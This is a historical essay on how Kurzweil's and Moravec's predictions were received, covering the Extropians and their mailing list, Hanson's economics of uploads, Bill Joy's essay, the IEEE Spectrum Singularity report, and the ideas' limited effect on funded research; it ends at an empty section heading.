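The physicist Paul Davies, reviewing Kurzweil's 2005 book in *Nature*, made the usual objection that exponential growth never lasts. Rabbits that reach a new country, for example, multiply only until the food runs out. Kurzweil had already answered that each technology levels off along an S-shaped curve and a new one then takes over. Computing had gone from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

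Four handovers are little evidence for a law. A replacement technology arrived each time, but that doesn't show that one must arrive, or that it will do so on schedule. Gordon Moore claimed far less for his own observation, telling Courtland (2015) in *The Law That's Not a Law* that when he wrote the original article he thought he was "just showing a local trend". Kurzweil mentioned a rival explanation from Randy Isaac of IBM, who regarded Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. If Isaac was right, the curve was smooth partly because companies spent whatever was needed to stay on it, and it is weak evidence about fields where nobody has made such a plan.

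Critics also complained that Kurzweil chose his data points. This is a minor problem for his graph of computers. He called the 49 machines "famous", and people may remember the ones that were unusually good value, but it is reasonable to graph the best machines available. His graph of great events, from the first cells through fire and the wheel to the World Wide Web, is much weaker. People remember more of the recent past and divide it more finely, so almost any list of milestones seems to speed up towards the present. Kurzweil replied in 2005 by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including an encyclopedia and a museum. This answers the charge that he picked the events himself, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the people who compiled the lists were also looking back from modern times.

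The most important objection is that computing power is not intelligence. Kurzweil agreed that the hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from copying the brain's design. He argued that this design could not be very complicated, because the genome that specifies it would compress to about a hundred million bytes, the size of Microsoft Word. He pointed to a working computer model of part of the hearing system as a start.

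His standard example of people underestimating such projects was the Human Genome Project. In *Expect exponential progress*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, he noted that researchers had collected only 1 per cent of the genome by the halfway point. They were on schedule, because the amount doubled every year and seven doublings turn 1 per cent into more than 100 per cent. But the project had a known number of letters to read, and biologists are still working out what most of them do. The neuroscientist David Linden made this point about the brain, where he thought data might well be growing exponentially while understanding grew only linearly.

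Modern AI has shown that both men were partly wrong. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that computers would learn by reading the world's literature, and language models now do, but brain scanning, which he called the most compelling route, had little to do with it. The models also learned without anyone first understanding the brain, so Linden's objection did not hold for them. It still applies fully to uploading, which does require that understanding.

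Other readers distrusted Kurzweil's dates because they fell within his possible lifetime. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045. The sceptic Michael Shermer wrote in Scientific American (*In the Year 9595*) that he becomes suspicious whenever a prophet places the greatest event in history within the prophet's own lifetime. This is a good reason to check Kurzweil's calculation, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

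### What readers took from the books

Kurzweil's graph spread more widely than his arguments did. Fortune described him showing about 400 people slide after slide of rising curves and telling them that scientists overlook how doubling every year means multiplying by a thousand in ten years. Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* brought his doubling times to a much larger audience. By April 2004, a blog called A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way was repeating only four dates, including 2023 for the computing power of a human brain at $1,000 and 2059 for that of the whole human race at one cent. The post left out his caveat about software and presented the dates as an extension of Moore's law, although Kurzweil's main claim was that the trend was older and broader.

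*Kurzweil's law* (2001), an article preserved in Kurzweil's own press archive, called *The Age of Spiritual Machines* a best-seller and credited it with reviving a debate that had long languished. The writer Scaruffi similarly credited Kurzweil's books and publicity with restoring AI's public image. Both accounts are impressions, and neither gives sales figures.

Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, conducted the only survey of readers. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* reported that 30 per cent of the robotics enthusiasts who responded had read at least one of these books, with Moravec and Kurzweil by far the most popular authors. Geraci considered the books a form of religious writing and wanted to show how far they had spread. He didn't give the number of respondents, the date or the wording of the questions. He recruited through the website robots.net and elsewhere, and people who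 like futuristic books were presumably more willing to answer, so it would be risky to apply the figure to hobbyists in general, let alone to professional engineers. The figure also doesn't show how many readers believed what the books said.

Geraci's visit to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute is more informative. Many of the older staff knew Moravec and had read *Mind Children*, yet many people there told him they had never discussed its claims before he asked. Quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction instead. Novelists had taken them up without the optimism, as in Charles Stross's fiction, where domineering machines use uploaded human minds as currency. Geraci's evidence suggests that roboticists knew the books but that the books had little effect on their daily work. They may have mattered more in computer science departments. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron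 Lanier said that books about the Singularity were as common there as pictures of the Rapture in an evangelical bookshop, though he was joking.

### Bill Joy's essay

The clearest case of the books changing a powerful reader's mind is Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which made many of the computers that ran the early web. In April 2000 *Wired* put his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" on its cover. Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, and challenged his fellow technologists to consider the morality of their work.

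Joy traced his worry to books he had read. He met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, received an advance copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and then read Moravec's *Robot*. He had read *Engines of Creation* years earlier. Joy named these books himself less than two years after meeting Kurzweil, which is strong evidence that they influenced him. He accepted the hardware forecast and expected computers by 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. But he rejected the books' optimism and wanted scientists to give up some lines of research altogether.

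Kurzweil and Joy then appeared together so often that people treated them as a matched optimist and pessimist. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil opposed giving up the research but wrote that he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the technology was possible. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating machines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but said this would take only 25 years because the rate doubled every decade. A steady doubling would take about thirty, although he also believed that the doubling was speeding up. A more serious problem is that nobody has a way of measuring a year of progress towards a machine that doesn't exist, as they can measure calculations per dollar.

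Joy's essay was famous at once, but many of his colleagues were indifferent to it. Within days, a headline on *Wired*'s own website summed up Silicon Valley's response as "Zzzzzzz". According to Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, the magazine *Brill's Content* put Joy on its list of influential people that November because of the essay. Kilty looked up the essay because of the listing, was badly disappointed and posted a point-by-point rebuttal. Joy's standing as an engineer made the forecast respectable, but his expertise was in software and computer design, and he relied on the same authors as everyone else for nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

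### The engineers' reply

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on the Singularity. Geraci gives the magazine's circulation as more than 385,000. The opening article, *Waiting for the Rapture*, criticized the science press for printing respectful and credulous articles, and attributed this partly to some believers' impressive achievements in other fields. The editors invited specialists in consciousness, robotics, nanotechnology, economics and philosophy, and with a few exceptions chose people who had not already taken a side.

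Most of the contributors were sceptical. The journalist John Horgan argued in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* that the brain is far too complex to replicate in a computer any time soon. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi were confident that a machine would one day be conscious, but much less hopeful that uploading would arrive in time to save anyone alive. Brooks (2008), in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, thought that powerful AI would develop gradually alongside people, not in a sudden "big bang". The physicist Richard Jones, who announced his article in *Coming soon (or not)* on his blog Soft Machines, challenged Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, which Kurzweil needed for his brain-scanning robots.

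In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) disputed the curve itself. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and an 80 per cent fall in child mortality in industrial countries. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change. His comparison is open to the same complaint as Kurzweil's list of milestones, as readers pointed out in the comments. One meant to agree with Nordmann but ended up listing many inventions since 1957, including the pocket calculator, pacemakers and satellite navigation.

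Nordmann had a better argument about borrowing growth rates. Semiconductor companies had made Moore's law come true for chips by spending heavily to meet it, and believers applied the same curve to biology and brain science. His example was devices that let people send signals to a computer by thought. Their speed rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that they would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that users had to concentrate so hard that the method was far more tedious than talking. In 2023 two research groups reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the pace of conversation. The enthusiasts' date was too early, but their prediction was more reasonable than Nordmann thought.

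Vinge closed the report by holding to his position. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, he imagined a research group getting one experiment right and transforming the world within hours. To support this, he cited how fast malicious software spreads and the rise of humans among the animals. The first comparison is weak, because a computer worm spreads quickly by copying itself, without becoming more intelligent.

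Readers disagreed about what the report had concluded. Geraci counted a majority of the essays against the Singularity. But jbcarr83 (2008), who posted the report to the technology site Slashdot as *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, thought that most contributors believed it would happen. Both readings are understandable, because most contributors accepted that a computer could in principle do everything a brain does but denied that this would happen soon. The opening article gives 400 years as an example of how long a conscious computer might take. The sceptics' long timescales now look badly wrong for machines that can reason and converse, but nothing has yet contradicted them for uploading.

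Four months after the report, Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, gave a talk called "Countdown to Singularity" at a conference in San Jose. In *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), a blog post written the next day, dw2 took the talk as a sign that businesspeople would soon find it impossible to dismiss the idea as irrelevant. dw2 added that whether the Singularity would happen was a slightly different question.

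## The Extropians and their mailing list

In the late 1980s, readers who took Drexler or Vinge seriously often had nobody to discuss the ideas with. The magazine *Extropy* brought some of them together in California. In 1991 the group, who called themselves Extropians, added an email list, where they argued about uploading, freezing the dead, private law and electronic money. They started by discussing other people's books and soon drew conclusions of their own.

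### How the group started

According to *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), Max O'Connor grew up in Bristol and studied at Oxford, where he became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor. He moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met another graduate student, Tom Bell. Bell, who wrote under the name T. O. Morrow, coined the word "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder. O'Connor renamed himself Max More because he wanted "a constant reminder to keep moving forward" (quoted in Hughes, 2002, *The Politics of Transhumanism*).

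The two men printed fifty copies of the first *Extropy* in August or September 1988, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Harvard published Moravec's *Mind Children* that October, so the book cannot have started the group. It did reach the editors early, since O'Connor reviewed it in issue 2, according to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*. When enthusiasts were assembling an online archive years later, a reader who had scanned seven issues replied to Deku-shrub's *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (2017) that only the second was still missing. The review's title shows that O'Connor paid attention to the book, but not what he thought of it.

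Seventeen issues of the magazine *Extropy* had appeared by 1996. The early ones covered whatever interested their editors, including monogamy, psychedelic drugs and the case against the state. Max More condensed the outlook into five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last was the belief, which he took largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that free individuals produce a better order than any planner can.

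More and Bell also founded the Extropy Institute, which organised conferences and sent members news. Its farewell letter, *Next Steps* (2006), dates the founding to 1990, while Hughes gives 1992. The magazine announced the launch in issue 9, the issue before March 1993's, which fits Hughes's date better, although the founders may have started work on the institute earlier. Hughes reports that most self-described Extropians never met another in person and took part only through the list.

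### What newcomers learned

The group answered newcomers' questions in a shared document. Part of it survives in Krieger, Forste and colleagues' *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, which lists ten books covering the basics of Extropian thought. They include *Mind Children*, *Engines of Creation*, Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken*, Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and the economist David Friedman's defence of doing without government. The list comes from one member, Eric Watt Forste, who was originally answering a slightly different question, so it is weak evidence that everybody read all ten. It does show which ideas a well-read member thought belonged together.

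The answer on uploading names Moravec as the most prominent researcher to have proposed it. It also explains why the Extropians preferred "uploading" to Moravec's term, "downloading". In computer networks, uploading meant sending a file to a machine with more capacity, and nobody would want to move into a smaller mind. Most people now use the Extropians' term.

Krieger and colleagues gave about 2035 as the most common guess for the Singularity, and one answer from 1998 supports it with arithmetic:

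1. A brain has 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, firing at most 1,000 times a second, which makes 10^17 bits a second.
2. A personal computer of 1998 handled about 1.9 × 10^10 bits a second, and hiring one engineer cost as much as 100 computers, or about 2 × 10^12 bits a second.
3. The brain was therefore about 50,000 times ahead.
4. Computing per dollar doubled every two years, so sixteen doublings, or 32 years, would close the gap.

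This is Moravec's method with a less careful estimate of the brain. Neurons rarely fire anywhere near 1,000 times a second, and using an average of ten would shrink the gap a hundredfold and bring the date forward by about thirteen years. The answer also assumes that total brainpower would start to jump rapidly as soon as the hardware arrived. It allows no time for writing the software, which Vinge had expected to cause delay.

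### Moravec's contributions

The magazine published two articles by Moravec. The second, "Pigs in Cyberspace", appeared in March 1993. Moravec (1992) told a correspondent, in a note sent with the text, that he had prepared it for a talk to the ALA, presumably the American Library Association, and not for the Extropians.

*Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) begins with a person who operates a distant robot body through a harness, gradually gives up the original body, and then has electronic parts replace the failing brain piece by piece. Moravec then imagines a universe that machines have turned almost entirely into computers. He allows 10^18 bits for a person with a simulated body and surroundings, or 10^24 for a city of a million. At one bit per hundred atoms, the solar system's roughly 10^56 atoms could hold 10^30 such cities.

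The inhabitants would have to trade their work for memory and computing time. Moravec thought a human mind would compete badly. It would need a simulated body that used a lot of computing, and it could understand the data around it only by picturing them as animals, books or coins. He compared it to a person in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, people would first drop the simulated body and then replace their own thought processes with better ones bought from AIs, until what was left was no longer human.

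In *Mind Children*, Moravec had presented uploading as a way to keep up with the machines. "Pigs in Cyberspace" suggests that this would not work for long, since people would keep up only by becoming another kind of machine. *Extropy*'s first principle was boundless expansion, and its editors printed the essay with no apparent discomfort.

In April 1994 Moravec gave the keynote address at the group's first conference, Extro 1, in Sunnyvale, California. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1994) takes up seventeen pages of the proceedings, which More edited. A text with the same title on Moravec's Carnegie Mellon site describes robot generations like those he had presented at the NASA symposium a year earlier. Hughes also refers to him as a member of the Extropian board. By the standard of influence used for Bernal and Ettinger, this is a strong connection, with a review, two articles and a conference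 paper. The influence ran mostly from Moravec to the group, since he had published his main ideas before it existed, though it did give him an audience.

### Hanson's economy of copies

Robin Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" best shows how the group developed an idea. Extropy printed it in 1994, the year after Moravec's "Pigs". Hanson, a doctoral student who had worked in AI research, asked what uploading would do to wages. He left aside whether the person survives the operation, the question that had occupied Moravec and his critics.

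He supposed that writing an intelligent program from scratch would turn out to be extremely hard, so that computers as powerful as the brain would arrive long before anyone knew how to make them think. He also supposed that scientists would learn how a synapse, a cell or a small cluster of cells responds to its neighbours, and how to record the state of each one in a particular brain. An engineer could then copy the brain into a computer without understanding it, as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how it works. The resulting upload could do a person's job.

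Hanson's economic argument depends only on uploads behaving like the people they were copied from. He conceded that some people would doubt whether an upload felt anything, but replied that it would have to act as if it did. If Searle was right and uploads had no conscious experience, employers would still hire them and wages would change in the same way. Pattern identity matters only to the first volunteers, and Hanson's argument requires only a few of them.

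His central example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to copy her. The copy would start with no possessions, but it could practise law at once, unlike a child, who needs decades of raising and training. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living.

Suppose that contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, a new computer brain and body cost $100,000, and lenders charge 10 per cent a year. An uploaded lawyer thinks life is worth living on $20,000 a year. A copy of her can then borrow the money for its own brain and body, pay $10,000 a year in interest and accept any wage above $30,000. Copying is worthwhile at $150,000, so she makes copies. Each copy lowers the wage a little, and she stops only when it reaches $30,000. If the price of a brain and body then halves, the wage falls to $25,000.

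One such upload may be enough, because her copies can fill every job in the profession, whereas an ordinary person who will work for very little fills only one job and hardly affects anyone else's pay. Lawyers who want more than $30,000 lose their work, even though the number of lawyers has gone up, and a large share of those who remain are copies of the same woman. If somebody else would accept $15,000, that person's copies displace hers.

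Hanson expected the process to spread to professions in which no upload had experience, because copies could borrow money for training. The number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could make bodies for them. Total wealth would rise, but the wealth of each copy would probably fall. Most people today would refuse to work for bare survival, but selection would favor the few who accepted, and they would soon make up most of the population. Investors would look for them because they were the best credit risks.

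Hanson expected selection over many rounds of copying to favour uploads that earned the best long-term return on their copies, not those that became as poor as possible. Such uploads would spend money on rest if it made them work better, but not on pleasures that did not pay for themselves. Selection would also favour a different attitude to death. A copy that ran out of money and lost its body would see this as something like being too drunk to remember a party.

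He also calculated that a person about seven millimetres tall could keep up with a brain running 260 times faster than ours, because an arm 260 times shorter can complete a movement in about a 260th of the time. The brain would use about 16 watts, and in air the whole person would glow "like Tinkerbell". Billions of such people could live in one tall building.

Hanson's argument is most open to challenge on what would happen to people who stayed human. He claimed that almost everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise and upload wages would go largely to repaying loans. This holds for people who own shares in the lenders, but someone who owns nothing except the ability to work would lose their income and get nothing in return. Hanson recognised the problem and advised readers to diversify into mutual funds and real estate. He also thought politicians should tax uploads rather than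 ban them, but admitted that political systems had often failed to find deals of this kind.

He also argued that politicians should not delay uploading, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and the eventual change would then be more sudden and favour the first few uploads even more. This argument depends on hardware improving at the same rate during a ban. He also neglected that a delay would give people time to set up the financial institutions that his own happy outcome requires.

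Hanson's condition has not held so far, because capable language models arrived before anyone had copied a human brain. A footnote in the essay comes closer to what happened. In it, he wondered whether the computers of 1994 were already good enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer. The argument about copying applies even more strongly to such a program than to a person, since the program needs only enough income to pay for its computer, not a life worth living. Hanson noted that savers should prepare in the same way if AI came first.

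Two decades later Hanson, by then an economics professor at George Mason University, expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). "Em" is his word for an emulated person. The book keeps the loans, the selection and the near-subsistence wages, and adds forecasts on subjects such as city life, management and friendship. He expected most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, and the economy to double about every month. This is a rare case of an idea moving from a small magazine to a university press with its main argument intact. The added detail makes the book more likely to be wrong, since each forecast about em society depends on the 1994 condition as well as on its own reasoning.

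### Members who later mattered

Several people who wrote for the magazine or posted to the mailing list became important in AI or cryptography. Reboil's contents list documents the writers. Old emails document two others. Yudkowsky (1996) mentions in *Nanotechnology* that he subscribed to the mailing list, and Brian Atkins (1997) posted to it about an article in *Wired*.

| Person | What they did among the Extropians | What they are known for |
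|---|---|---|
| Hal Finney | Wrote on electronic cash, issue 10 | Received the first Bitcoin payment, in 2009 |
| Nick Szabo | Wrote on "smart contracts", issue 16 | Later cryptocurrencies run programs under that name |
| Ralph Merkle | Wrote on uploading, issue 11 | Helped invent public-key cryptography in the 1970s |
| Robin Hanson | Proposed betting markets in ideas, issue 8 | Prediction markets and the economics of uploads |
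| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Subscribed by 1996 | Warnings about the dangers of AI |
| Brian Atkins | Posted in 1997 | Co-founded an AI institute with Yudkowsky |

The table shows that these people were present, not that the group gave them their ideas. Merkle's work in cryptography is older than the magazine, and electronic cash was already a research subject. *Extropy* probably helped by putting such ideas next to related work from other fields. Issue 15 printed an introduction to digital cash alongside an article by Lawrence White, an academic economist, and More's discussion of Hayek's proposal to let private firms issue money. Few other magazines in 1995 would have covered both a cryptographic problem and an economic reason for solving it in the same issue.

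Yudkowsky seems to have drawn subject matter from the group but also been annoyed by it. In his 1996 message to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, he explained that many list members had talked about contacting this person but none had, because the concept of "actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to them.

### The press in 1994 and 1995

In October 1994 *Wired* published a long article by Ed Regis on the Extropians, which Hughes credits with greatly increasing the group's visibility. Regis had attended Extro 1, and the Extropians already admired him for writing *Great Mambo Chicken*, one of the ten basic books.

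The London *Observer* followed with a cover story by McClellan on 26 March 1995, whose subtitle called the Extropians a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". It opens in a suburban flat, where a man named Jay Prime Positive explains which bodies he would like after he uploads himself. It also describes the Extropian handshake, in which two people link hands and reach for the sky. The Institute was a room upstairs in More's apartment. It had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people were on the mailing list. More admitted that it was "just scraping by". The *Ottawa Citizen* reprinted the story on 1 April as McClellan's *Up, up and away* (1995).

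McClellan was amused but not dismissive. He noticed that More argued wild ideas so calmly that listeners found themselves agreeing, and he wrote that scientists in respectable American laboratories discussed the same things. But his readers learned much more about the handshake than about the arguments. He mentioned Hanson's theory of uploads in half a sentence and left out its conclusions about wages. The coverage gave the movement a public image, and most newspaper readers now saw uploading as something that eccentric Californians wanted.

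Later coverage was less favorable. In August 1998, Moss (1998) quoted a *Wired* article on wearable computers to the list. Its writer had met some people who called themselves Extropians "like Hans Moravec and Timothy Leary" and described them as a reminder of the technology's dark side.

### Criticisms and answers

Most of the criticism was about politics. In 1996 the journalist Paulina Borsook debated More on *Wired*'s website and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. Hughes, a sociologist who supported transhumanism, thought that the group's hostility to government left it unable to answer ordinary worries about whether new technologies would be safe or fairly shared. He wanted transhumanists to follow the more liberal World Transhumanist Association, so he was not a neutral observer, but he cited a poll of the list from early 2002. In it, 56 per cent called themselves libertarian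 or anarchist, more than 80 per cent were men and more than half were under thirty. List members chose whether to respond, so the percentages give only a general picture.

More told McClellan that the Extropians were open to everyone and that the benefits would trickle down over time. David Krieger argued, in an answer that a later editor of the FAQ adapted, that progress needs both variation and selection, and that only Extropians accepted both because conservatives disliked variation and the left disliked selection. This argument explains why members saw the politics and the technology as one subject, but it doesn't help people who are selected against. More later changed his mind somewhat. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), version 3.0 of his principles, replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". Hughes reports that More's commentary on the new version also defended the rule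 of law and civic responsibility, and denied that the philosophy was libertarian.

Hanson had tried to calculate who would lose, but Moravec gave a harsher answer. According to Hughes, when the critic Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social and economic effects of robots, he replied that they were largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

In his 1997 book *Escape Velocity*, Dery also accused the Extropians and similar groups of loathing their bodies. When McClellan had raised the same complaint two years earlier, More replied that he liked his body a great deal, and that uploaded people would want new bodies and only a more effective brain. This is a fair answer for More himself, but it works less well for "Pigs in Cyberspace", in which competition eliminates people's bodies even if they like them.

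These critics paid less attention to a scientific weakness. The magazine published a good deal about artificial neural networks, including a seven-part series by Simon Levy, although Moravec considered them a dead end. It published much less about real brains until issue 16, which had pieces on brain imaging and neuroscience pioneers. Merkle, a computer scientist, and Hanson wrote its best-known articles on uploading. Hanson inferred from the general character of physics that a good enough model of each brain part must exist, though he admitted it might be hard to find. He also warned that the first uploads would probably go mad because of missing details such as hormones. To explain the scanning, he referred readers to a report that Merkle had written in 1989 at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto.

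The group checked its ideas informally. More said he published only what seemed to him scientifically possible, and he thought the Extropians only followed chains of reasoning further than other people did. Outside readers are especially useful for checking long chains, since ten steps that are each 90 per cent likely have only about a 35 per cent chance of all being right. Hanson thanked Moravec, Vinge, Finney, Szabo and More, among others, for comments on his drafts. These readers were clever and well informed, but most of them already thought uploading was possible.

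Members did criticise one another. Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the Institute, recommended Moravec's *Robot* in a 1998 review for the list, *Moravec's "Robot"*, but had misgivings about the book's last third, where the physics reminded him of ideas that the novelist Greg Egan had made more entertaining. After Moravec's 1998 paper on the brain and computer hardware, the journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies carried an exchange in which Hanson suggested that AI researchers could have pooled their computers. The reply, apparently Moravec's, was that giving all the equipment to one laboratory in a hundred would have gained about seven years and lost the field most of its funding. Both sides had already accepted that computing power was the main obstacle.

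### Why the Institute closed

More moved the magazine to the web in February 1998, announcing that it had "uploaded". The last Extro conference was in 2001, with Ray Kurzweil as the keynote speaker. By then the Institute had become more of a campaigning organisation. Humanity+, the later name of the World Transhumanist Association, preserves a description of that conference as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against opponents of new technology. In May 2006 the Institute's president, Natasha Vita-More, told the list that the Institute would close. Vita-More (2006) wrote in *Extropy Institute's Future* that the board was closing it because it had served its mission and achieved its goals.

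The Institute had not achieved the goals in its first principle, which included an unlimited lifespan and the removal of political limits. Its claim of success makes sense only if the goal was to get such subjects discussed. *Chapter's End* (2006), published at Fight Aging!, took it that way. It credited people like the Extropians with bringing life extension in from the fringes and connected the Institute's "open salon" to almost everyone of note in that field. A libertarian blogger at History News Network put the word "victory" in quotation marks.

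Other reasons were less flattering. The Institute had been short of money since at least 1995, and Hughes writes that the list's aggressive style of argument drove away people who shared its interests, including women. He says the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom organised the World Transhumanist Association in 1997 for people who wanted the technology but with a wider range of political views. The Association started an academic journal, which suited university researchers better than the Extropians' magazine.

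Closing the Institute stopped very little work, because it had never run a laboratory or funded a research programme. Finney, Szabo and Hanson had done their work elsewhere and brought it to the list to debate it. Once the web had separate forums for cryptography, ageing and AI, they no longer needed one that covered them all. By the time the Institute closed, Yudkowsky, who had complained that the members only talked, had been running another institute with Atkins for six years.

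## What the ideas changed in funded research

The Extropy Institute never ran a laboratory, so if the ideas affected science, they did so mainly through the governments, universities and foundations that fund research. They could have influenced robotics, artificial life, nanotechnology and brain emulation this way. An invitation to speak at a conference is weak evidence of an effect, because organisers also invite speakers to entertain the audience.

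### Robotics

On his visit to Carnegie Mellon, Geraci found little sign that Moravec's speculation had affected robotics research, though its effect should have been clearest in that field, where Moravec had worked for decades. Geraci concluded that robotics research "does not and cannot depend upon" promises of immortality. Someone building a six-legged robot for a classroom, or a robot that fights fires, has no use for such promises.

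Roboticists did adopt Moravec's technical work. In the 1980s he and Alberto Elfes developed maps that divide a floor into small squares and record how likely each square is to contain an obstacle. Such maps became standard in robot navigation, and engineers can use them without accepting his ideas about uploading.

Moravec eventually left for Seegrid, which made robots to move goods around warehouses. He wrote to Geraci that he was too busy building the future to discuss it. Geraci recalled this in a 2018 essay for CenSAMM, a centre that studies apocalyptic movements, and judged that Moravec's vision looked little closer to being realised than it had in the 1980s. That is still a fair judgement about uploading, but language models soon made it a poor one about machine intelligence.

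### Artificial life

In September 1987, a year before *Mind Children* came out, Moravec presented his argument at a five-day workshop at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Christopher Langton had organised it for researchers who studied lifelike behaviour in chemicals, computers and machines, a field that barely existed at the time. Langton thought life was a process that could in principle run in something other than living tissue. Moravec made a similar claim about persons with his idea of pattern identity, so he was a natural choice of speaker.

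*Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos* (Yaeger, 1987) records Moravec's forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence in 20 to 50 years, between 2007 and 2037, depending on whether one wanted it in a supercomputer or in some future Macintosh. Larry Yaeger attended for Apple, which had a project to simulate animals and their surroundings. Drexler gave a talk on molecular machines. His manner made Yaeger cringe a little, but Yaeger found the underlying ideas "dangerously close to unassailable".

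The proceedings printed Moravec's talk as a 34-page chapter, *Human Culture* (1989). It comes between a paper on genetic algorithms and one by the biologist Richard Dawkins in the contents list at dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. Moravec hoped for machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". Wright's *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (2026) quotes this and argues that the technology industry was receptive to the vision.

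Moravec's forecast of faster computers was less useful to the researchers at the workshop because it did not solve their main difficulty. Every simulated ecology contained only the genes its programmer had put there. Selection could favour one gene over another, so the simulated foxes might become better at catching rabbits, but no fox could develop a behaviour that the program did not already allow. A faster computer would only search the same fixed set of possibilities sooner. Dawkins, who demonstrated a program that bred drawings of creatures from sixteen types of gene, had reached the same limit. Yaeger reported that nobody at the workshop could suggest a way round it.

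In his notes, Yaeger named the models of behaviour and ecology, neural networks and genetic algorithms as most relevant to Apple's project. His favourite talk was John Pearson's, about a simulated piece of cortex that organised its own map of a hand's fingers and rearranged it when the sensory input changed.

The field then grew quickly. About 160 scientists attended the 1987 workshop, and about 340 attended the second conference in February 1990, according to Yaeger's *Artificial Life II Conference Report* (1990). The Santa Fe Institute and a Los Alamos research centre sponsored the second conference. No evidence connects this growth with Moravec's contribution. He probably benefited more from the workshop than it did from him, since his forecast of machine descendants appeared in a scientific volume beside work by respected biologists.

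### Nanotechnology

Geraci makes a much bigger claim about nanotechnology research. He writes that advocacy "by Kurzweil and others" led Congress to double its spending on it. He gives no amounts or dates and cites no source for the doubling.

The federal government began its National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across many agencies, in the 2001 budget year. Its budget rose from about $460 million that year to about $860 million in 2003. In April 2003 Kurzweil testified before a House committee, and on 3 December President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. Spending reached nearly $1 billion in 2004 and about $1.5 billion in 2008.

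Spending did double, but most of the increase came before Kurzweil spoke, so he cannot have caused that part of it. He may have helped to keep legislators enthusiastic. After the Act, spending grew by little more than half in four years. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, but Congress still had to vote the money each year.

The initiative also had more conventional supporters, including Drexler's critic Richard Smalley, who had testified to Congress in favour of nanotechnology research in 1999. The money went mostly to chemistry, materials and electronics at very small scales. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* had done much to make the word "nanotechnology" exciting, so it may have helped win support for the subject, but most of the researchers who received grants were not trying to build what the book described. The Act ordered a study of whether manufacturers could use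 molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves. Chemists could already make molecules do that on a small scale.

The speculation did affect the wording of the law. The Act requires the programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It did not fund anyone to build such an intelligence. Judging by the documents, this wording is the clearest effect the ideas had on American science policy before the recent boom in AI.

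The ideas also had sympathisers inside the funding agencies. In 2001 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a conference on the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and brain science. Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, and William Sims Bainbridge, one of its programme directors, edited the proceedings and argued that improving human performance should be a national priority at every level of education. Bainbridge later suggested that technology would eventually offer immortality, and that its real rewards would replace the comforts of religion. He was also a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make mind uploading possible.

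A believer in such a position might well matter, but outside reviewers assess most applications to the foundation, and Geraci names no grant awarded because of Bainbridge's views. His other examples are also about language. In 2007 a report by the Joint Economic Committee of Congress cited Kurzweil, discussed the Singularity and concluded that nanotechnology's effect on society was hard to overestimate. A document that the polling company Ipsos MORI prepared for the British government took intelligent machines seriously but described them as unlikely, and some scientists dismissed it as uninformed. The phrase "converging technologies" became common in European discussions of technology policy. These examples show that policymakers had heard of the ideas, but not that they funded them.

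### The Oxford roadmap

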